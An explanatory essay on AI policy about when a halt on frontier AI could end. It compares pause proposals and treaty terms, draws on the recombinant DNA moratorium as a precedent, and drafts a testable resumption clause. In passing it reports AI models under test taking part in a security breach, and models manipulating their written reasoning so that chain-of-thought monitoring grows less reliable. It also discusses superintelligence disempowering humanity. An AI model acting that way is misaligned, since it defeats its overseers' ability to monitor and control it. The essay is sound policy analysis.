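# Conditions for resuming frontier AI development after a halt over missing alignment assurance

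## What a halt over missing assurance is, and what proposals say about ending it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models on large clusters of specialised chips. Training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times to set hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical values, called weights. These weights, rather than rules written by engineers, determine how the model behaves.

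An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when unobserved. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), separates goal alignment (whether a system tries to do the task in front of it) from value alignment (whether it keeps to general principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is new). Long-term worries mostly concern value alignment. Alignment assurance is evidence that would justify an independent judge in relying on a system's alignment. A model could be aligned without anyone being able to show it, so a person can support a halt solely because assurance is missing, without believing that present models have bad aims.

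### From missing assurance to a halt

Developers have to judge from training and tests how a model will act in situations that differ from both, and Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise. He gives the example of OpenAI models that, while under test in July 2026, took part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents kept to a boundary against tricking people into helping them, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

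Researchers cannot yet establish whether a model is aligned by examining its internals. They can sometimes find and activate features of the weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, but they do not understand most of how the model works (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). OpenAI relies mainly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write.

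This implies a halt only with further premises, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supply. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity, so developers would have no chance to learn from the first failure. They also compare a 10% chance of extinction with the accidents that the nuclear industry and many other fields adopt strict safeguards against, which are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

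The 10% figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Nobody can check such a number against past cases, but the survey shows that a sizeable share of specialists do not treat the risk as negligible, which is nearly enough for the argument from other industries.

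Pachocki accepts much of the diagnosis but does not ask for a general stop. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes developers will slow down voluntarily until they share common safety bars. One reason he stops short of a general halt is that advances in alignment have so far come out of general progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, needed models that reason in words. If that pattern holds, a complete halt would also cut off a source of the evidence needed to end the halt. Scher and colleagues reply that using early advanced systems to solve alignment requires those systems to be already aligned, or safe to use even if misaligned, and they think neither is likely. For anyone drafting conditions for ending a halt, the most important disagreement is probably whether anyone can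 obtain assurance without building stronger models.

### Four kinds of halt

A halt is a stop to training or developing AI above a stated level, imposed by one company, a state or a treaty. Four kinds appear in the debate, and they differ in what starts and ends them.

A fixed-term halt ends on a set date, after which work resumes unless somebody acts to extend the halt. The best-known proposal for one is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, asked for a six-month halt.

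A triggered halt begins only after a dangerous result. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents one such proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would pause AI once their safety institutes judged its risks, including loss of control, unacceptable. A trigger is attractive because researchers have stronger models to study by the time the halt begins, and because more people will support a rule against a system with demonstrated dangers. Scher and colleagues object that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. If merely running a system could cause a catastrophe, the halt has to come before anyone trains it.

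Another kind of halt starts at once and lasts until a condition is met. Unlike a fixed-term halt, it continues if nobody decides anything. A resumption condition is a requirement that, once met, permits work to restart, wholly or in part. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this a "relaxation condition" and reserves "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement altogether. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a halt of this kind for superintelligence, describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

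A permanent halt has no resumption condition. Finke notes that some authors would never allow certain levels of AI capability, in which case an agreement doesn't need one.

The word "conditional" causes some confusion because people use it both for halts that a condition starts and for halts that a condition ends. A single halt can be both. For example, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed incidents, and each still needed a decision about when to restart. Anyone who writes a condition for starting a halt therefore also needs to write one for ending it.

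### What the main proposals say about their own end

Several proposals set a compute cap, which limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform while training a model. The table also includes texts that set no compute cap, such as the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in late 2025. Hardin (2026) reproduces the statement in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Another such text is OpenAI's position on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop their own successors, which Lehane (2026) set out for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* is the source for both the campaign group's own terms and the length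 of the 2023 letter's pause.

| Proposal | What would stop | Words on its own end | Kind of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 (as described by PauseAI) | Development of advanced AI | "six-month pause" | Fixed term |
| PauseAI | Large general models above 10¹² parameters (weights), or above 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or with capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4 | "when building provably safe AI becomes possible" | Until a condition holds |
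| Statement on Superintelligence, late 2025 (Hardin) | Development of superintelligence | "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in" | Until a condition holds |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and research that advances toward superintelligence | "no longer catastrophically dangerous" | Unlimited in law, until conditions hold in intention |
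| OpenAI, September 2026 (Lehane) | Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement | "unless and until it can be done safely" | Until a condition holds; covers something not yet happening |

PauseAI's condition looks like the most demanding of these, but the group words it in several ways. On one page, it asks for "a good enough consensus that we know how to develop aligned AIs", however powerful they are, and for systems to do so carefully and democratically. The same page also says the pause should last until people can prove that AI can be built safely. The version of the formal proposal in PauseAI (2024) would hold training at the level of GPT-4 until people know how to build stronger systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

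These wordings would lead to different decisions about resuming development. If researchers proved a safety property for one small, specialised system, provably safe AI would, on a literal reading, have become possible, and development could resume. Under the consensus wording it could not, because the proof would not cover more powerful systems and no proof can establish democratic control. Specialists might also come to agree that a method works without anyone having proved it. A review body, meaning the people or institution that judge whether a condition holds, would need to know which wording applies. PauseAI would let authorities approve certain training runs so that researchers can gather evidence from larger systems where they can assure safety.

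OpenAI states its condition for proceeding in a single adverb. A second post, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, repeats it twelve days later and adds, in a passage quoted by Business Today, that whether and how to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". The company also admits that it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By OpenAI's own account, then, the condition is unmet, but the company gives no test for recognising when it has been met.

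The scope is also uncertain because AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* explains that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. OpenAI's restriction applies to the autonomous version, and the company continues to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. Lehane asks governments for shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop, but does not mention restarting. The international standards OpenAI proposes would not create a body to rule on restarting either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the standards are technical, that national governments would choose whether to adopt them, and that OpenAI does not intend them as a system for licensing or approving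 models.

### The conditions in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft has the most detailed provisions for ending a halt of the five proposals. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as necessary, potentially decades, and name four conditions that lifting it "may include".

The first requirement, which concerns people and institutions, is a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems. Governments would see how researchers' judgment had fared on easier problems before relying on their judgment about superintelligence.

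The draft also calls for an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. Researchers could have a good record with weaker systems and still disagree about this, since that success does not guarantee success with much stronger ones. The draft does not specify whose agreement counts or how much dissent is compatible with consensus.

Strong controls on misuse and proliferation come next. Alignment alone doesn't prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user intends will also help a user who intends harm. Proliferation is the spread of powerful models, or of the chips and knowledge needed to make them, to people whom no one supervises.

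The last condition is a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. Finke explains that competing companies cannot slow down without being overtaken, even if each might prefer to, whereas a single project could decide how to divide its effort between safety and capability. Finke also assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits. On that reading, ending the halt would allow one supervised project to proceed, but private companies could not return to their earlier work.

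Beyond these four, Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before restarting. Each added condition makes the halt harder to end. For example, a dispute over employment policy could keep it in force after the alignment question was settled. The phrase "may include" does not settle whether all the conditions are necessary. Finke treats the global project as one of several necessary conditions, which is the natural reading, though a negotiator could argue for another.

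The draft articles on revision and duration contain none of these conditions. The agreement has unlimited duration under Article XV. Amendments under Article XIV need consensus in an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council holds a review conference every three years. A technical body may propose new compute thresholds, but either Council member can veto them. The draft therefore specifies who would decide whether to end the halt, but does not oblige them to lift any limits when the conditions hold. Either country could keep the halt in place alone. Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits.

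### Detailed restrictions and brief exits

The restrictions in the same draft are far more exact. Its 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025. Owners would have to place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. The definition of a cluster specifies the network bandwidth between machines. A state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. An appendix sketches six stages from first talks to superintelligence. The early stages list many measures, while the final one, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", is one sentence stating that the world implements the solutions it has found.

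PauseAI also says more about the halt than about how it would end, setting three limits on what developers may train but giving the ending only a phrase. The Statement on Superintelligence and OpenAI's position are brief about both. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) follows the same pattern as PauseAI. It draws on a proposal for a moratorium above a set amount of computing that would last "until experts and policymakers are confident" of safe development. Such confidence is subjective, so two governments can disagree about whether they have reached it.

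Finke writes that the mechanism for weakening or ending such agreements "has received little attention", and that some people see the lack of agreement on it as a barrier to having a treaty at all. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that states criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit provisions deal with a country that wants to leave before the treaty's goal is met.

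A reasonable defence of brevity is that nobody yet knows enough to write the technical conditions well. Finke sets out criteria for judging such conditions but doesn't recommend any particular one, and would have a new organisation draft them during the first five years of the halt.

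## How the recombinant DNA moratorium ended

In 1974 biologists halted part of their own research because nobody could estimate its dangers. Unlike the treaties in Finke's survey, the halt began with a statement of how it would end, and it lasted seven months. The restrictions that replaced it lasted much longer, and US officials loosened them in stages until 1982.

### What the scientists stopped

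Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers assemble from the genetic material of different organisms. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a typical experiment. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and joins it to a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome) and viruses that infect bacteria serve as vectors. The researcher then puts the joined DNA into a host cell, where it multiplies.

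Researchers usually inserted recombinant DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory worker swallowed a few altered cells, a new gene might therefore spread through the bacteria that people carry.

Participants at a 1973 conference voted to raise the risk with the National Academy of Sciences, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress. The Academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974, its eleven members published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two types of experiment.

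Type 1 experiments might introduce antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacterial strains that lacked these traits. Type 2 experiments joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses. The signatories feared that bacteria carrying such molecules could spread among people and possibly raise cancer rates. They asked only for caution with DNA from animal cells, much of which contains sequences also found in tumour viruses.

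Under the letter, scientists could resume the deferred work once the hazards had been "better evaluated" or once adequate methods existed for preventing the molecules from spreading. Good containment would end the halt even if nobody had learned how dangerous the molecules were. The closing paragraph is worded more loosely, and says scientists would wait until "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and some resolution of the open questions had followed. A reader could take this as a lower bar, because an attempt need not succeed.

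Berg's committee did not say who would judge whether either condition held. It asked for an international meeting early in 1975, so the pause began with an approximate deadline for scientists to discuss it again. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this research, to consider setting up a committee to oversee hazard tests and write rules.

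The signatories conceded that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone followed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar: restarting on a promise of containment

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning this research, along with experts on its hazards, so many participants had a stake in the outcome. In the final session, participants debated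 a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. They disagreed about how to assess particular risks, but nobody challenged the recommendation that most of the work could go ahead under suitable safeguards.

They knew very little when they agreed to this. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) write in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult even for the limited work then under way. Little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and less about whether the added DNA would help or hinder their survival. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying DNA from animals or plants could infect higher organisms.

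The scientists had therefore met the condition about evaluating the hazards only weakly, if at all. They relied on the other condition, containment, which was only partly ready. Physical containment means laboratory equipment and working practices that keep organisms in. Biological containment means using hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants believed that weakened organisms could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but researchers were still developing them.

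Conference participants dealt with this gap by attaching conditions to individual experiments. They sorted the work into four levels of risk, each with its own safeguards. At the lowest level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, the laboratory needed air locks, showers and systems to treat exhaust air and waste. Most work that joined animal virus DNA to bacterial vectors required a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to grow poorly outside it. Scientists now had permission in principle to do the deferred Type 2 experiments, but they usually had to wait until somebody had built a suitable host.

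Experiments stayed off limits if they used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues describe the assigned risk levels as interim, to be raised or lowered with experience.

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the Asilomar conference as having endorsed the moratorium. This is misleading for anyone using the case as a precedent, because the participants ended the general pause, kept a short list of prohibitions, and put graded rules on the rest of the field.

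### The guidelines of June 1976

An NIH committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Fredrickson, NIH director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee scaled "conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He held a public hearing on the draft and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) announced that they took effect the same day for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their funding. The rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the summary of the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

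The committee set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant standard microbiological practice. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, including safety cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated laboratory like those used for dangerous infections.

There were also three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, with existing vectors. For EK2, researchers had to modify the host or the vector and show in laboratory tests that a marker gene on the vector almost never survived outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required further tests of the same properties in animals, including humans or other primates. The NIH director had to certify each EK2 and EK3 system.

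Every experiment needed a combination of the two. The table gives some of the levels Singer lists for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher uses a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
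| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Bacteria of the lowest hazard class that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

NIH ranked primate DNA as the most hazardous because it might carry viruses or genes that could harm humans. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977, so scientists could do shotgun experiments with primate DNA only in the few P4 laboratories. By then NIH had certified a few EK2 systems. One used χ1776, a weakened strain of *E. coli*, with either of two plasmids.

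Ordinary research produced some of the evidence needed to relax the rules, because researchers could work under less restrictive conditions as they learned more about their material. A researcher who purified a DNA fragment to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes could lower either physical or biological containment by one step. The requirements fell further once a researcher had isolated and rigorously characterised a single line of cells.

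NIH set containment levels high and intended to lower them only on substantial evidence. It was cautious, for example, with polyoma and SV40, two animal viruses that cause tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Doctors had injected millions of people with SV40 in contaminated polio vaccines in the 1950s, with no sign of related harm by 1976. NIH still set stricter containment for SV40 than for polyoma, because SV40 can infect humans and polyoma apparently cannot.

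Researchers covered by the guidelines still could not insert genes for the most potent toxins, such as those that cause botulism and diphtheria, or deliberately release organisms containing recombinant DNA.

### What researchers learned about K-12

E. coli K-12 mattered more than any other organism because, as Johnson reports, about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used it as the host. The practical question was what would happen if a laboratory worker swallowed the bacteria.

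In 1975, researchers published a study of how E. coli K-12 survives in people who swallow it. According to Singer's summary of the 1976 guidelines, the strain appeared harmless in itself. It usually didn't settle in a normal bowel or multiply much there, so a small accidental dose should not spread widely. But it stayed alive on its way through the gut and could in principle pass its vector to bacteria that live there permanently.

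For the plasmids that NIH allowed, this transfer needed two steps. The K-12 cell first had to pick up another plasmid, one able to move between cells. That plasmid could then help move the foreign DNA into a third cell. Researchers usually could not detect this two-step transfer in laboratory conditions designed to resemble natural ones.

They had similar evidence about lambda, the bacterial virus they used most as a vector. Stomach acid tends to destroy lambda, and the *E. coli* strains of the normal gut are mostly resistant to it. In at least one test, a person swallowed a large dose and no lambda was detectable in the faeces afterwards. NIH noted that the reassuring results might not apply to people who were taking antibiotics or had certain digestive conditions, and recommended that they stop this work until they recovered.

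These results all concerned whether the bacteria or their DNA would spread. They could not show that a gene from a tumour virus would be harmless to a person who had swallowed it. They also applied only to K-12 and its vectors, and NIH urged researchers to develop other hosts because different strains of *E. coli* live so closely with humans.

In June 1977 the committee drew on a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that gathered old and new information about bacterial hosts and vectors. Fredrickson regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines had not consulted more widely, especially with experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. The case for relaxing the rules therefore came partly from new experiments and partly from what experts already knew. Anyone appointing a review body for AI might avoid a similar delay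 by deciding early which disciplines it needs.

### Thirty months with no way to amend the rules

According to Fredrickson, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The annual review NIH had promised did not lead to a revision, because NIH had set out no procedure for making even minor changes. Officials had feared that formal procedures would slow changes to the rules, but without them the guidelines stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced.

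The NIH committee began revising the rules in January 1977 and published a proposal in September. Officials then held a public hearing and more expert meetings. They published a new version in July 1978, held another hearing and went through 170 letters. Much of the opposition was to the process for changing the rules, although some critics also challenged particular containment levels.

In May 1977, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff sued that month to block the Rowe-Martin study, which NIH intended as an assessment of the risks and which might have helped settle whether opponents of the research were right. In March 1978, a court refused to block the study. The committee's proposal for looser rules had appeared six months earlier, so NIH did not wait for the study before moving to relax them.

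Congress considered replacing the guidelines with a law. Between 1976 and 1979, members introduced twelve bills, with proposals ranging from licensing to a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete. None passed. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to divisions in Congress over how far to trust scientists to regulate themselves. Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because NIH could revise them more easily than a law, though it had not yet used that advantage.

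The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and added an amendment procedure. Anyone could propose a change, which had to appear in the government's official journal at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee discussed the proposal in public, and the NIH director decided. According to Fredrickson, the new rules also provided for their own elimination once they were no longer needed. The government added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology.

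### The relaxations of 1980 to 1982

Once NIH had a procedure, changes came quickly.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments, and for many of them notice only to a local safety committee |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for further hosts, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
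| April 1982 | A general revision, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The July 1981 exemption freed the largest share of the work because so many studies used K-12. It came seven years after the Berg letter and followed a request from representatives of the local safety committees.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allen Campbell proposed relaxing the guidelines further by making them a voluntary code with no penalties, while keeping the ban on prohibited experiments. A working group rejected the voluntary code. The main committee then drafted its own version, which replaced the outright prohibitions with warnings, but eventually voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group. Her version kept the rules mandatory and still required advance approval for certain experiments. The final relaxation was substantial,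 but less than some of the original signatories of the halt had come to want.

### Whether the evidence justified the relaxation

The National Library of Medicine writes that NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* experiments after none had caused harm, and that decades of later research have accidentally produced no new epidemic pathogen. But before 1979 the absence of accidents was weak evidence that the organisms were harmless, because scientists working under the guidelines had been containing them, and well-contained dangerous bacteria would have caused no accidents either. The findings about survival in the gut are stronger evidence because they concern what happens after containment fails.

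NIH published its plan for a programme to assess the risks in April 1979, three months after the first major relaxation of its containment rules. Its own principle was that containment should be reduced only when substantial information supported the change. On a strict reading of that principle, NIH arguably should have run more of the programme before relaxing the rules.

In its defence, NIH didn't lift all the restrictions at once. It exempted K-12, the host researchers understood best, and a few other hosts, and kept rules for the rest. The director could also have proposed a tighter rule through the same procedure if a later test had gone badly. The long safety record since suggests that the early fears were exaggerated, but it cannot show that officials had good enough reasons to think so in 1979.

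The biochemist Erwin Chargaff also objected that an agency could not properly regulate research that it funded. NIH opened the committee's meetings to the public, and the government brought in lay members, including a former congressman as chairman. Fredrickson at first worried that lay members would not follow the science, but later found that they eased the political tension. These changes made the decisions more open, but the conflict of interest remained because the NIH director still made the final decision.

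### Why this halt could end, and how far AI is similar

The fear about recombinant DNA could be divided into fairly narrow factual questions. Researchers could measure how long K-12 survived in the gut, how often a plasmid moved between bacteria and whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory. Pachocki finds that AI lacks a theory of generalisation, and without one, a good test result is a poor guide to how a model will act in other situations. Biologists also had to extrapolate from their tests, but they knew enough to name exceptions to their findings, such as people taking antibiotics.

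They could also run the tests safely, because a P4 laboratory or a host like χ1776 would limit the damage if an organism turned out to be dangerous. PauseAI's idea of approved training runs assumes that comparable containment is possible in AI, which Scher and colleagues deny for the most powerful systems. Models under test caused the Hugging Face breach, which gives some support to their worry.

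NIH eventually had a body with the power to change the rules and a procedure for doing so. The delay before 1979 shows how long rules can stay in force after the evidence stops supporting them if there is no such procedure. MIRI's draft treaty has one, but its two vetoes could cause a much longer delay than NIH's, with no director able to break a deadlock. The risk of extinction may justify that delay.

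The restrictions were graded by risk, so scientists could do low-risk work while they prepared for riskier experiments, and NIH could relax the rules for one category without changing the others. Compute caps similarly let researchers keep studying AI models below the limit. But findings carry over less reliably from smaller AI models to larger ones than from one laboratory to another. E. coli K-12 is the same bacterium in a P3 laboratory as in a less strictly contained P1 laboratory, whereas a larger AI model is a different system from the smaller one that researchers tested.

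## Writing a condition that can be judged met or unmet

NIH could write precise containment rules because biologists knew what to measure. Two reviewers with the same survival test results would usually have agreed on whether a weakened host qualified. Nobody has a comparable measurement for "broad scientific consensus" or "provably safe AI", so anyone drafting a resumption condition for AI has to find one. The drafter also has to decide whether meeting the condition obliges the review body to lift the halt, who has to supply the proof, and how much risk may remain.

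### What the condition measures and who must prove it

A necessary condition has the form "work may restart only if X", so the review body can still refuse when X holds. A sufficient condition has the form "work shall restart if X", which removes that discretion. With necessary conditions alone, nobody can say when the halt will end. Finke does not regard any of the technical conditions in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* as sufficient in isolation. AI companies already apply necessary conditions before releasing a model, and Finke encourages them to develop these into sufficient ones. A drafter can also list several requirements and oblige the review body to let work restart once all of them hold.

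Whether the requirements are joined by "and" or "or" also matters. Berg's committee joined its two conditions, on hazards and containment, with "or". If it had used "and", the moratorium would probably have outlasted Asilomar.

People ultimately care whether restarting leads to catastrophe. Nobody can observe that in advance, so a workable condition has to use a proxy, something observable that tends to go with the outcome. The compute cap is also a proxy, in its case for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they expect models trained at their proposed cap to become more capable as algorithms and data improve. A condition for raising the cap therefore combines an uncertain measure of danger with an uncertain measure of control. Finke suggests that governments might avoid the problem by restricting capabilities directly,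 such as the ability to self-replicate, but nobody can yet specify capability levels in a way that resists manipulation.

The burden of proof determines whether a halt continues when the evidence is inconclusive, which is likely to happen often with AI. The halt continues if developers must show safety, but ends if regulators must show danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, which would put the burden on developers.

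There are good reasons to agree with them. Developers hold the models and records, so they can produce the evidence most easily. A review body that waits too long can still allow development to resume, but it may be unable to correct the mistake of allowing it too early. But delay also does irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that advanced medicine might eventually prevent many such deaths. A reasonable compromise is to start with the burden of proof on developers and shift it to objectors once developers have produced the evidence the condition specifies. An objector would then have to name a hazard that the evidence misses and propose a test for it.

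### Finke's criteria and ratings

Finke judges conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition is met when the risks have fallen far enough, even if people try to manipulate it. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the condition is met and that all the signatories trust the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes, since it may otherwise break the agreement. Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

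Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and that they expect large economic gains from AI. Governments that feared AI less would care relatively more about the other three criteria. Even on Finke's assumptions, third place seems low for verifiability. If the United States and China disagree about whether an accurate condition has been met, its accuracy won't help them end the halt.

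The ratings cover seven types of condition.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date, with a vote on renewal | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
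| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's resilience) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body writes the condition | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Finke's discussion rates precedent for an agreement without any condition as low, but the table lists it as medium. The high verifiability rating for "no incidents" also looks too generous, because Finke admits that people may disagree about whether to attribute harm to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer.

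No type of condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. An accurate condition has to track how future systems will behave in situations nobody has tried, while a verifiable one has to concern something people can count or date. Anyone can check whether a fixed date has passed, but the date contains no information about risk. A council of experts could weigh everything relevant, but governments could dispute its judgment.

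Tests fall somewhere between the two, and much depends on how the condition is worded. In one test that Finke describes, testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. They succeeded in many individual cases, but no tester succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The system would have met the condition "no tester succeeds in every case within 3,000 hours" but failed the condition "no harmful output". Both are easy to verify, but the public challenge suggests that the first would have been a poor guide to safety.

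### How each side could game a condition

Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet a condition whether or not doing so serves its purpose. They could train models on the kinds of questions testers ask, or submit an unusually tame system as representative of their work. If the halt instead ends on a fixed date, developers who expect it to lapse can spend the time preparing a larger effort, so the risk on that date may be greater than the drafters foresaw.

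Opponents of restarting can also manipulate a condition. Someone could deliberately cause incidents to keep a "no incidents" condition unmet. The AI Risk Repository, which Finke cites, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a literal requirement of no incidents would probably go unmet even without sabotage. If the condition is a global project that must include a particular country, that country can prolong the halt by staying out. Opponents on an expert council could also prolong it by repeatedly asking for one more study.

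A drafter can make both kinds of gaming harder. Developers have less room to game the condition if the review body chooses the testers itself and keeps the test questions secret. Opponents have less room if the condition sets a deadline for rulings, counts only incidents relevant to the halted systems, and does not require any one country's participation. These protections conflict to some extent, because a hostile review body could use secret tests to raise the standard without admitting it. Publishing the pass mark in advance and keeping only the questions secret would reduce that danger.

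### Rewriting "when AI can be built safely"

A drafter can turn this phrase into a testable condition by replacing its vague parts one at a time. The numbers below are placeholders.

1. "AI" could mean anything from a spam filter to superintelligence. The drafter could limit the condition to one training run of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.
2. "Safely" does not identify a hazard. The drafter could name two, that the model evades its developer's monitoring and that it substantially helps someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties.
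3. "Can be built" would hold if anyone, anywhere, succeeded once with any system. The condition should instead require results from the developer who wants to restart.
4. Those results have to come from a model that already exists. The drafter could require testers to examine the developer's largest permitted model for a set time, and permit the larger model only for testing until the review body makes a second decision.
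5. "When" leaves open who decides and what happens if the evidence is unclear. The condition needs a judge, a deadline and a default.

The result might read as follows.

> The review body shall permit a developer to train one model with up to 10²⁵ FLOP, for testing only, if the developer's largest permitted model has passed the following test. Testers chosen by the body must have spent at least 3,000 hours on that model, using questions the developer had not seen, and found no case in which it evaded monitoring or substantially helped anyone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. The body shall publish its ruling and reasons within 90 days of an application. If the evidence is incomplete, the existing limit remains.

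Two reviewers could apply most of this clause and reach the same answer, although they would still need a definition of "substantially". The clause is easier to verify but less accurate, because it covers only two hazards and relies on a smaller model's results to predict a larger model's behaviour. If training the larger model is dangerous, as Scher and colleagues fear, restricting that model to testing may not be enough. A drafter would therefore want to combine this requirement with other kinds of evidence.

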